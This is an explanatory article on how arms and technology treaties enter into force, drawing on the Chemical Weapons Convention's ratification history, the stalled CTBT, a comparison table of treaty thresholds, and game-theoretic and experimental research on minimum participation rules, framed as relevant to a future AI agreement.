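# Entry into Force and Provisional Application of Arms and Technology Treaties, and What They Mean for an AI Agreement

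## What happens between signing a treaty and being bound by it?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. For most treaties on weapons or technology, signing does not yet bind a state to the duties in the text. Those duties begin at entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding on the states that have consented to it. This usually happens only after states meet a condition set in the treaty, such as a number of ratifications or ratification by particular states. Some treaties enter into force within months, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has been open for signature since 1996 and is still not in force. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would also need a condition if it took the form of a treaty, and the drafters' choice of condition would determine when, or whether, it bound anyone.

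The general rules on how states make treaties stand in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the Vienna Convention for short. It is a fair specimen of its own subject: it opened for signature on 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years later. A companion convention of 1986, which covers treaties made by international organisations, was still not in force when the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) appeared. (The Commission is the body of jurists that drafts such rules for the United Nations.)

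### The stages, in the case of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention illustrates these stages well because each has a recorded date. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's fact sheet *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) explains that the treaty bans an entire class of weapons and backs the ban with elaborate verification measures.

The negotiating states first adopt the treaty, which settles its wording. Adoption requires the consent of all of them or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote unless they choose another rule. It doesn't commit any state to join, so a government can vote for a text and never sign it. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, adopted the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 3 September 1992 and sent it to the UN General Assembly, which commended it and asked the UN Secretary-General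 to open it for signature. OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018), a table kept by the organisation that administers the treaty, is the source for this history and most of the dates that follow.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. After three days, signing moved to New York, where it continued until the treaty entered into force. By then the treaty had 165 signatures, according to the OPCW (1997). A state that signs a treaty authenticates the text, which means it confirms that this is the version the negotiators agreed on. If the treaty also requires ratification, the state signals by signing that it intends to join. Article 12 of the Vienna Convention also allows states to agree that signing alone will bind them, but signing the Chemical Weapons Convention did not by itself bind a state.

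Next, each government obtains whatever approval its own law demands. Treaties usually leave this step to the states. The CTBT, for instance, has signatories ratify "according to their respective constitutional processes" (quoted in CTBTO's *Signature and Ratification Guide*, 2024). Many constitutions call a parliamentary vote "ratification", but in international law ratification is a separate, later act. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), the basis for the Vienna Convention, strongly emphasizes this difference because the two were often confused. A parliament's vote permits the government, under domestic law, to commit the state abroad, but the state has made no commitment to other states until the government does so.

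The government commits the state by depositing an instrument, a formal document declaring consent to be bound. It deposits the instrument with the treaty's depositary, which for the Chemical Weapons Convention is the UN Secretary-General. According to ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, a depositary checks whether each instrument meets the formal requirements, keeps it, and notifies the other states. For a treaty with few parties, the depositary is usually the government that hosted the signing.

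The time between signature and deposit varied widely by state. Fiji signed on 14 January 1993 and six days later became the first state to deposit its instrument. Lesotho did both on one day in December 1994. Myanmar signed on the same day as Fiji but did not deposit until July 2015.

Under Article XXI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty would enter into force 180 days after the 65th instrument of ratification was deposited (US Department of State, *Article XXI Entry into Force*). The OPCW's ratification dates show that Hungary deposited the 65th on 31 October 1996, so the treaty took effect on 29 April 1997. Fiji had ratified more than four years earlier but was not bound until that day.

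A state that never signed a treaty can join it later by accession, and it then has the same obligations as a state that signed and ratified. Syria deposited its instrument of accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, and the treaty bound it from 14 October.

### Signatory, contracting state, party

A signatory is a state that has signed a treaty, although newspapers often use the word for any state involved with one. A contracting state has consented to be bound, whether or not the treaty is in force. People usually call this a ratifying state, although a state can also consent by accession. A party is a state that has consented and for which the treaty is in force. Fiji, for example, was a contracting state to the Chemical Weapons Convention from January 1993 to April 1997, but not yet a party. UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36*, a guide to a treaty on shared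 rivers, advises readers never to call a contracting state a signatory, to avoid this confusion.

A treaty can have states in several of these categories at once. As of 3 October 1997, about five months after the convention entered into force, OPCW's *Status of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (1997) listed 99 parties, 67 signatories that had not ratified, and one state that had deposited its instrument but was not yet bound. From the dates, that state must have been Guyana, which had done so on 12 September and became a party on 12 October.

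A state can also remain a signatory indefinitely without ratifying. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris on the first day but had not ratified it by June 2018. The convention has been in force since 1997, but its obligations do not bind Israel, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent.

### Article 24, paragraph by paragraph

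Under Article 24(1) of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that it provides or that the negotiating states agree on. The article sets no minimum number of states and no maximum wait, so a formula that has failed for decades is as lawful as one that works within a year.

Under the second paragraph, a treaty with no such provision enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound, unless they have agreed otherwise. The International Law Commission regarded this as the only general presumption that existing practice justified. In 1962 it had considered another presumption, that a date fixed for depositing instruments was also the date of entry into force, but dropped it because it doubted that negotiators always intended this.

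The unanimity rule makes sense for a treaty between two states, but it is harsh for a large conference. *Art. 21 Para. 2* (1969), a paper sent to some of the delegates in April of that year, while the Vienna Convention was still being negotiated, pointed out that a conference can adopt a text by vote, and that states which had voted against it or abstained would then have to ratify it before it could enter into force for anybody. The paper called that result "ridiculous". The Vienna Convention defines a negotiating state as one that took part in drawing up *and* adopting the text, and a state that voted no arguably did not take part in adopting it, but the definition does not settle the point. Drafters of a multilateral treaty therefore have good reason to specify how it enters into force, since leaving this out could give every negotiating government a veto.

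Under the third paragraph, a state that consents to a treaty already in force is bound from the date of its consent, unless the treaty provides otherwise, as many do. The Commission noticed in 1966 that more and more treaties delayed a state's obligations after its consent, often by thirty days, but it chose not to make this a general rule, leaving negotiators to include a delay where they wanted one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that joins after entry into force is bound from the thirtieth day after it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession.

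Under paragraph 4, certain provisions apply from the moment the treaty's text is adopted: those on authenticating the text, expressing consent, the manner and date of entry into force, reservations (a state's declared exceptions), the depositary's functions, and other matters that necessarily arise before the treaty is in force. If no provision had legal effect before entry into force, the treaty could never start, because the clauses on how it enters into force and who serves as depositary would have no effect either. The Commission's 1966 draft did not address this problem.

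These are roughly the final clauses of a treaty, and in the chemical weapons case they applied well before the treaty entered into force in 1997. Governments signed in Paris under its signature clause when the treaty did not yet bind anyone. The Secretary-General acted as depositary throughout and also corrected the text. The depositary's status page, United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons*, lists notices of correction from August 1994, January 1995 and February 1996. Paragraph 4 does not cover the ban itself, because a treaty can be opened for signature and instruments collected without requiring any state to stop producing a weapon.

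### The parts of an entry clause

Article 24 leaves the condition to the negotiators, so any treaty's entry clause needs a close reading. The clause can have up to five parts: how many states must ratify, which states must ratify, how long the treaty waits after the last required deposit, any earliest possible date, and a waiver that lets willing states go ahead among themselves if a condition is unmet. The CTBT's entry clause, quoted in a United Nations (2010) chart of treaties awaiting entry into force, looks much like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes the two useful to compare.

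| Part of the clause | Chemical Weapons Convention | CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| How many states | 65 | 44 |
| Which states | Any | The 44 listed in Annex 2 |
| Waiting period | 180 days | 180 days |
| Earliest date | Two years after opening for signature | Two years after opening for signature |
| Waiver | None | None |

The CTBT requires fewer ratifications than the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the second row shows why it is harder to bring into force. Any 65 states could start the Chemical Weapons Convention, so another state could replace one that stayed out. The CTBT needs all 44 states listed in its annex to ratify, and without a waiver, its entry-into-force clause gives the others no way around a refusal.

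A waiting period gives governments time to prepare and lets more states join from the start. Between Hungary's deposit and 29 April 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, 22 more states deposited instruments in time to be bound from the first day. Twelve of them, including China and the United States, did so in the four days before that date. The treaty needed 65 states and began with 87. Negotiators choose the length of the period. A recent agreement on marine life in the high seas met its conditions on 19 September 2025 and, according to a United Nations notice that autumn, was due to enter into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026.

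A treaty's earliest date for entry into force matters only if ratifications come quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not enter into force before 13 January 1995, but only 20 states had deposited their instruments of ratification by then, so the date had no effect. It would have mattered only if 65 states had ratified within about eighteen months of the convention's opening for signature in Paris.

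### One treaty, many starting dates

"In force" therefore has two meanings. A treaty enters into force in general once, when states have met its condition, and then separately for each state that joins later. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Suriname signed it and deposited its instrument the day before, so it became a party on 29 April. Cuba had signed more than four years earlier but deposited its instrument on 29 April, which made it a late joiner, and the treaty bound it from 29 May.

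Some duties run from a state's own date. Article III of the Convention, in the copy of the text at the University of Oslo, gives each party 30 days to submit its declarations, counted from when the treaty enters into force *for it*. Cuba thus had until late June, a month longer than Suriname. Other duties run from the general date. Parties must destroy their chemical weapons within ten years of the Convention's own entry into force, as NTI, a non-profit organisation that tracks arms treaties, explains, and a state that joined in 2000 did not get a fresh ten years. It had until 2007. (States that joined after the ten years were up must destroy their stocks as soon as possible.)

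### What can happen in the meantime

Fiji's four-year wait was long, but states that ratified the CTBT early have waited much longer. International law offers three kinds of interim arrangement for the period before a treaty enters into force.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has consented to be bound has the same duty before the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. This interim obligation is much narrower than a duty to carry out the treaty.

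Under Article 25, states can go further and agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The International Law Commission gives urgency and the wish to build trust as typical reasons. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a state can end its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

A preparatory commission is a temporary body, usually made up of signatories, that sets up the treaty's organisation before the treaty enters into force. It can draft rules, hire staff and set up equipment so that the permanent organisation does not have to start from nothing. Its draft rules can also take effect before the permanent body approves them. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the preparatory commission's rules applied provisionally until the new seabed authority formally adopted its own, according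 to a United Nations account of treaty practice.

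## How many ratifications do treaties require, and what follows from the number?

Arms and technology treaties have required between three and 65 ratifications to enter into force, and some also specify which states must ratify. The table lists fourteen treaties by the time each took from opening for signature to entry into force, rounded to the nearest month.

| Treaty | Condition | Waiting period | Opened for signature | In force | Months |
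|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | The UK, the US and the Soviet Union | None | 8 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 2 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | 30 days | 22 Apr 2016 | 4 Nov 2016 | 6 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 5, including the UK, the US and the Soviet Union | None | 27 Jan 1967 | 10 Oct 1967 | 8 |
| Mine Ban Convention | 40 | 5 to 6 months | 3 Dec 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 15 |
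| Arms Trade Treaty | 50 | 90 days | 3 Jun 2013 | 24 Dec 2014 | 19 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The UK, the US, the Soviet Union and 40 others | None | 1 Jul 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 20 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 30 | 5 to 6 months | 3 Dec 2008 | 1 Aug 2010 | 20 |
| High seas biodiversity agreement | 60 | 120 days | 20 Sep 2023 | 17 Jan 2026 | 28 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 22, including the UK, the US and the Soviet Union | None | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | 36 |
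| Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty | 50 | 90 days | 20 Sep 2017 | 22 Jan 2021 | 40 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | 180 days | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 52 |
| Moon Agreement | 5 | 30 days | 18 Dec 1979 | 11 Jul 1984 | 55 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 20, including Canada, Hungary and every state with a quota of eight or more incoming flights | 60 days | 24 Mar 1992 | 1 Jan 2002 | 117 |
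| CTBT | 44 named states | 180 days | 24 Sep 1996 | Not in force | Over 360 so far |

Seven of these treaties require a set number of ratifications, which can come from any states. Among these, the number required is a poor guide to how long the treaty took to enter into force. The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications and took 55 months, slightly longer than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65. The Arms Trade Treaty and the Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty both required 50 ratifications followed by a 90-day wait, but the first took 19 months and the second took 40.

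How much governments want a treaty probably matters more than how many of them it needs. The conventions on mines and cluster munitions came out of talks that willing governments had organised among themselves, outside the usual disarmament forum in Geneva, and both were in force within two years. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. (Seven treaties spread over nearly half a century can't support a firm rule, of course.)

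The number of ratifications required determines how many states can be missing when a treaty enters into force. About 197 states can join most of these treaties, so with a threshold of 65, two thirds of them may still be outside on the first day, possibly including the states that matter most to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention nearly started that way.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the US Senate

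When Hungary's deposit started the 180-day countdown in October 1996, neither the United States nor Russia had ratified. The Convention would enter into force the following April whether or not they did. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) noted that they were the only states that openly possessed chemical weapons.

The United States was slow to ratify the Convention, even though Republican administrations had negotiated and signed it. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in November 1993. The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. Its committees held hearings through 1994, but the full Senate did not vote, and Republicans then won control of it. Jesse Helms, who opposed the Convention, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. In the autumn of 1995 he stopped the committee's work on all treaties because his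 plans to reorganise the State Department had stalled, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification Timeline*.

The Senate was due to vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention on 12 September 1996, in the middle of a presidential campaign. Just before the vote, Bob Dole, the Republican candidate, sent the Senate majority leader a letter setting conditions for the treaty, and the White House asked for a postponement. *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force*, an editorial in that month's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, described the conditions as deliberately impossible and reported that there had seemed to be well over a two-thirds majority until the letter arrived. By then 63 states had ratified, and the editorial treated entry into force the next spring as virtually certain. Senators could therefore see the deadline coming in September, but the vote still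 did not go ahead.

If the United States had missed the date, its clearest loss would have been a say in setting up the new organisation. A State Department spokesman said in November 1996 that prompt ratification would assure the country a seat on the 41-member Executive Council, which oversees how the Convention works in practice. The first conference of the parties was to open on 6 May 1997 and choose both the council and the director-general (Leklem 1997, *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*). Because of the thirty-day rule for late joiners, even a government that ratified on 29 April, as Cuba's did, was not yet a party when the conference opened. Council members serve for up to two years, so missing the first election could have kept the United States off the council for a year or more.

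Another concern was that Americans could not have served on the teams that inspected other countries' chemical plants and weapons stores. Article VIII of the Convention reserves inspector posts, and almost all other staff posts, for citizens of parties.

The United States would have lost little business by ratifying the chemical weapons treaty a few months late. John Holum, the head of the US arms control agency, warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, because parties would have to restrict chemical trade with countries outside the treaty. But *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the automatic trade penalties from May 2000, three years after entry into force. Some rules applied from the start, including a ban on supplying outsiders with the most dangerous chemicals, but those chemicals have few commercial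 uses.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, reasonably called the deadline "artificial" in April 1997, because the United States could legally ratify at any time afterwards. Ratifying slightly late would still have done harm, but mostly to American influence over the organisation and much less to the chemical industry.

### How far the clock explains the vote

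The Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, after 41 months, and Clinton deposited the instrument the next day, four days before the deadline. The deadline very likely influenced this timing, since the party leaders had agreed a week earlier to hold the vote on a date that still allowed the United States to become an original party. The late rush of deposits by other states, including China, suggests that the deadline hastened their ratifications too.

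In *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, Parachini (1997) credits the deadline with moving the treaty to the front of the political agenda. He had chaired a coalition of organisations that ran public education on the treaty during the debate. He writes that the administration had made little effort before 1996 and postponed its planning meeting four times that autumn. It approved a plan for a full campaign in mid-December, about six weeks into the countdown.

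But the deadline is only one of around ten causes that Parachini lists. The election was over, so Republicans could support the treaty without handing Clinton a victory over their own candidate. Madeleine Albright, the new Secretary of State, made it a priority. The chemical industry lobbied for it, and seventeen former senior commanders signed a letter of support.

The administration also made concessions to win the vote. Helms let the treaty out of his committee after Clinton's officials agreed to the reorganisation he had wanted since 1995, which merged separate agencies into the State Department. The two sides attached 28 conditions to the Senate's approval, which Clinton (1997) said in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". Clinton also promised Trent Lott, the majority leader, that he would be prepared to withdraw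 from the treaty if other states abused its provisions on chemical cooperation in a way that threatened supreme American interests.

These bargains mattered because the outcome was uncertain until the last few days. Approval needed 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, and supporters counted 15 to 20 Republicans as undecided. Then, on 23 April, Dole reversed his position and came out in support of the treaty, saying that the 28 conditions answered his concerns. Lott announced his support during the final day's debate. Republicans split 29 to 26 in favor, and the treaty would have failed if eight of those 29 had voted against it.

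Russia faced the same deadline. It had an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, and its government, like Clinton's, supported the Convention. But its parliament let the deadline pass, citing the cost of destroying the stockpile, and Russia didn't ratify until November 1997. A deadline evidently can't produce a ratification when the main obstacle is a government's lack of money.

Most plausibly, the deadline got the treaty onto the Senate's calendar and the concessions won it the votes. The deadline may also have led to larger concessions, since Helms knew the date as well as the White House did and could get more as it approached.

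The Senate resolution that Helms wrote contained five further conditions, most of which would have kept Clinton from depositing the instrument in time. One barred the United States from joining until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and every state sponsor of terrorism had ratified. Another required Clinton to wait for Russia. If these had survived, American law would have required specific states to ratify first, the kind of condition that the negotiators had left out of the Convention. The Senate removed all five by majority vote.

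A treaty can put this sort of pressure on a hesitant government only if it can take effect without that government. Parachini noted in 1997 that the CTBT lacked this advantage because 44 named states had to ratify it, which left senators without a firm deadline and let opponents ask why the Senate should approve a treaty that might never take effect. The Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999, though Parachini had also noted that it lacked the Republican origins and industry support that had helped the Chemical Weapons Convention.

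### In force without the states that matter most

The pressure may also fail, in which case a treaty that requires only a set number of ratifications enters into force without the states whose conduct it was meant to change. The Moon Agreement, the extreme case, makes the moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to set up an international regime for mining them once mining is about to become feasible. The Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, the Netherlands and Austria supplied the five ratifications it needed, and none of them could have sent a mission to the moon. The United States, Russia and China have never signed, and India and France have signed but not ratified. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left seventeen parties.

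The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also needed five ratifications, but three of them had to come from the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union. It entered into force in eight months with both leading space powers bound. Those two joined because they wanted the treaty, which they had largely negotiated between themselves. The clause requiring their ratification only ensured that the treaty could not enter into force without them. The Moon Agreement would still not be in force if it had the same clause.

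The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty bans the possession, testing, use and threatened use of nuclear weapons. It reached 50 ratifications in October 2020 and entered into force the following January. Norwegian People's Aid's 2026 *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* counted 74 parties and 25 further signatories at the end of 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had signed or joined, and neither had any of the 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. The Austrian government funds the Monitor, which openly favours the treaty.

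Defenders of such a treaty can reply that it binds its own members and builds a norm, a shared expectation about acceptable conduct that may in time influence states outside the treaty. Norwegian People's Aid argues that each state that joins gives up both nuclear weapons and the protection of an ally's, and adds to the political pressure on states that keep them. On this view, 50 was a sensible number because requiring nuclear-armed states to ratify would have let them prevent the norm from becoming law. The CTBT offers some support for this argument. At the end of 2025 it had 178 ratifications but was not in force, while the Prohibition Treaty had fewer than half as many and legally bound its parties.

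The survey's figures on speed modestly support the defenders. It compares how quickly five treaties on weapons of mass destruction gained members after opening for signature. The Prohibition Treaty fell behind the other four after about three and a half years, then recovered some pace after the COVID-19 pandemic. It still has fewer members than any of them had at the same age, but its growth has since roughly followed that of the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Norwegian People's Aid concludes that those treaties, too, needed years to acquire their present authority.

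That comparison covers how many states joined but not which ones. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not enter into force without the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, so both bound major weapons powers from the first day. The Prohibition Treaty has matched their growth, but no major weapons power has joined it. Its growth has also slowed. In 2025, only Ghana ratified it and only Kyrgyzstan signed it.

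There is little sign so far that the norm has changed how states outside the treaty behave. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that nuclear warheads available for military use rose from 9,272 in 2017, the year the treaty opened for signature, to 9,745 at the start of 2026. Some states under an ally's nuclear protection attended the first two meetings of the parties as observers, but none of the 31 that vote against the treaty at the United Nations came to the third, in March 2025. The survey links their absence to the security situation in Europe and blames the wider nuclear build-up on relations between the major powers. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody can know how many warheads there would be without the treaty. Still, 152 of the world's 197 states already act in line with all its prohibitions, far more than have joined it, so most parties probably had to change very little.

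### Conditions that come before signature

The table measures delay from the day a treaty opens for signature, so it leaves out any delay before that. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Organization's assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, will enter into force thirty days after the sixtieth ratification. But no state can sign or ratify it until the assembly also adopts an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them.

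Governments could not settle the details of that exchange, so they adopted the rest of the text and kept negotiating. At the end of 2025 they were still working on the annex and aimed to bring it to the assembly in May 2026. In committee, 124 countries had voted for the main agreement and none against, but without the annex none of them could ratify it and count toward the required 60.

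## Why make one state's obligation wait for others?

A government can give up a weapon without a treaty and without waiting for other states. Yet Fiji ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on terms that did not bind it until 64 other states had also ratified. Economists explain such terms with a public-goods game. A public good, such as a cleaner atmosphere or a lower risk of war, benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it.

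Suppose ten identical states can each practise restraint, for instance by giving up a weapon. A state that does so loses 4 units of benefit but provides 1 unit to every state, including itself.

| States that restrain | Net gain of each | Net gain of each other state | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 42 |
| 10 | 6 | None left | 60 |

Suppose each of ten states can restrain itself, which takes 4 units of benefit from that state but gives 1 unit to every state, itself included. A state that restrains itself alone loses 3 units overall. If four states do it, those four break even, and if all ten do, each gains 6. But whatever the others do, each state is 3 units better off without its own restraint, so if each decides alone, none restrains itself and none gains anything.

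Now suppose they write a treaty that binds nobody until all ten have ratified. Once nine have ratified, the tenth gains 6 by joining them and nothing by refusing, because without its ratification the others won't restrain themselves either. Every state is in this position, which economists call being pivotal. The condition also removes the fear of being bound alone, because states lose nothing if the treaty stalls. If the treaty instead bound each state as soon as it ratified, and then stalled at three members, each member would lose 1.

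A threshold of seven works the same way for seven states. The eighth would gain 4 by joining and 7 by staying out, so it stays out. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, state the general result that if the threshold is high enough for members to profit, either exactly that number joins or nobody does.

An outcome in which no state joins is an equilibrium, meaning that no state can do better by changing only its own choice. If two or more states stay out of a treaty that needs all ten, one more ratification will not bring it into force. Gerber and colleagues note that one can call this outcome unstable, since a state would lose nothing by ratifying anyway. But ratifying a real treaty uses up parliamentary time and political goodwill. If a government expects the treaty to fail and ratifying lowers its payoff by even 0.1, it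 does better not to ratify. A threshold makes it safe to join, but governments still have to believe that enough others will join.

### Who would agree to a threshold?

No outside authority can force states to keep an agreement, so staying in has to be in their interest. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines this problem with two models. In the first, the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders are determined together. In the second, states deal with each other indefinitely, and any punishment for a breach must be one they would not later bargain away. Barrett concludes from both that agreements can improve little on no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

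The ten-state game roughly shows why. Suppose the treaty has no threshold, and its members restrain as long as they at least break even. With five members, one can leave and gain 4 instead of 1, because the other four will carry on. With four members, a departure would make the rest stop restraining, so nobody profits by leaving, but the four gain nothing by staying. The agreement therefore shrinks to four members, its smallest workable size, and produces a total gain of 24 out of a possible 60.

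With a threshold of ten, the group size at which one refusal stops everything rises from four to ten. *Modesty pays* (Finus, 2004) lists minimum participation clauses among the changes the standard model needs to explain treaties with high participation, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. *Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993) had already found that the best ratification level is fairly robust to changes in circumstances, and that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. This result is much more hopeful than Barrett's, whose models do not restrict the size of the agreement.

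States that hope to free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves, have a less obvious reason to accept a threshold. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models this as a three-stage game in which the states set the threshold themselves before deciding whether to join. In equilibrium they choose a threshold that binds, and a partial coalition forms.

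McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, give a reason why states might choose a high threshold. When identical states vote on the threshold, they don't yet know which of them will join. If each of the ten states has the same chance of joining, its average payoff is 2.4 with a threshold of four, 4.2 with seven, and 6 with ten. A state that is certain it will stay out would prefer a threshold of nine, which would give it 9, but it still gets 7 with a threshold of seven and nothing without a treaty.

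All this assumes that the states will keep to the threshold. If the tenth state refuses to join, the other nine could drop the condition, go ahead without that state and gain 5 each. A tenth state that expects this will refuse, since it gains 9 by staying out and only 6 by joining. The condition therefore puts pressure on a reluctant state only to the extent that the others cannot easily waive it.

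### Thresholds in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested the theory on 72 people in twelve fixed groups of six, over twenty rounds. In each round the group first voted on a threshold from one to six, and members could see each other's intended votes. Then they decided one by one whether to join, knowing how many others had joined or declined. A contribution cost 10 and gave each group member 4.5 on average, so the members of any coalition of three or more gained more than they contributed.

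In half the groups, the best outcome required all six members to contribute. These groups adopted a threshold of six in 72% of rounds, and when they did, all six joined about 95% of the time. Contributions averaged 4.8 out of 6, and earnings reached 87.5% of the maximum. McEvoy and colleagues compared this with three experiments that had similar incentives but no threshold, where the figures were 22%, 58% and 60.5%, though those games differed in other ways.

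The other groups did much worse. For them, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so it was best for three members to contribute and three to free-ride. They adopted a threshold of three in 49% of rounds and a threshold of six, which wasted three contributions, in 26%. When the threshold was three, a coalition formed in only 28 of 59 rounds. Contributions averaged 1.95, and earnings came to 68.7% of the maximum. A group that contributed nothing would have earned 54%, so these groups captured only about a third of the available gain.

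Eighteen of the 31 failures occurred because people who had voted for a threshold of three then refused to be the third member. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Such a person is happy for three others to pay, but would rather have no coalition than pay while others free-ride.

Gerber and colleagues imposed the threshold instead of letting players choose it. They had 196 students in Hamburg play ten rounds in groups of four. Each player had 20 units, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each member of the group. Players who joined an agreement had to contribute everything. If all four joined, each ended the round with 32 units. If three joined and the fourth contributed nothing, the three ended with 24 each and the fourth with 44.

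| Rule | All four joined | Three joined | Agreement formed | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | Not allowed | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three must join | 9% | 35% | 44% | 9.3 |
| Four, or three if that fails | 35% | 18% | 53% | 12.4 |

The lower threshold did not produce more agreements, and the differences in how often one formed could be due to chance. Contributions, however, were clearly lower under the rule of three. Each player could hope to be the one left out, and players were less willing to join. In *Not It*, McEvoy studied this temptation separately and found that players were more likely to rush to opt out when free riding paid more.

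The third rule resembles a treaty whose members can waive an unmet condition. Fewer groups reached full membership under this rule than under strict unanimity, which suggests that the fallback weakened the pressure to agree at the first attempt. However, that difference was only weakly significant, and average contributions did not differ significantly between the two rules. On this evidence, a fallback does modest harm at most.

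A rule requiring everyone to join succeeded 95% of the time in McEvoy's experiment but 57% of the time in the Hamburg experiment, where every player still stood to gain 12 units. The most likely reason is that the Hamburg students decided simultaneously and could not see whether the others were joining. They also had not chosen the rule. Ratification is more like McEvoy's experiment because it is public and happens one state at a time, but McEvoy's players had sixty seconds to decide, while a government can delay for decades.

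States can also try to attract members by requiring less of them. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, compared several ways of setting what members must contribute, with no minimum number of members. Few players joined when members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole, and a smaller fixed contribution did not attract more. More joined when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal applied to all members. But groups came close to the best possible result only when everyone had to take part in setting that minimum, and nobody can compel states to do that.

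### What unanimity costs in a large group

Both threshold experiments favour requiring everyone when everyone's contribution matters, but their groups had only four and six members. If each state has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all four members of a small group ratify is about 81%. For the 44 states that must ratify the CTBT, the chance is about 10%.

| Condition | Chance of being met |
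|---|---|
| All 44 states | 10% |
| Any 40 of the 44 | 93% |
| Two named states | 90% |
| Two named states and any 38 of the other 42 | 85% |

On average, 2.2 of the 44 states will fail to ratify, so a condition that tolerates four absences usually succeeds and one that tolerates none usually fails. For a 50% chance that all 44 ratify, each state would need to be 98.4% likely to do so. Requiring two named states lowers the chance of entry into force much less than requiring dozens, including many whose absence would hardly matter.

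### Holdouts

These figures assume that each state decides independently, but governments watch each other. This can make entry into force more likely. If all 44 states followed one leader, they would all ratify whenever the leader did, with a probability of 95%. It can also make entry into force less likely. If every refusal led four more states to refuse, the requirement that any 40 ratify would fail whenever a single state refused, and the chance of meeting it would fall from 93% to 10%, the same as for unanimity.

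A holdout can also demand concessions in return for ratifying. In the ten-state game with a threshold of ten, the first nine states to ratify gain nothing until the tenth does, and then each of them gains 6. The last state can therefore demand up to 54 from the others, in money, trade terms or changes to the treaty, without leaving them worse off than they would be with no agreement. Every state has a reason to delay because it would like to be last. Russia later held a position of this kind under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

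A threshold of nine weakens the holdout considerably. After eight ratifications, either of the two remaining states can complete the treaty, so neither can charge much for doing it. (Each would still prefer the other to go first, since the one that joins gains 5 and the one left outside gains 9.)

A refusal also lets other states hide their opposition. Once one state has firmly refused a treaty that needs everyone, the others lose nothing by not ratifying, and outsiders cannot tell which governments oppose the treaty and which are merely waiting. The Hamburg experiment offers some evidence that refusals spread even when the agreement can proceed without everyone. Under the rule of three, players were less likely to join after a round in which three paid and the fourth stayed out. Groups that had just failed to get all four members also formed fewer agreements of three than groups that had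 used the rule of three from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players took the first failure as a sign that somebody meant to free-ride.

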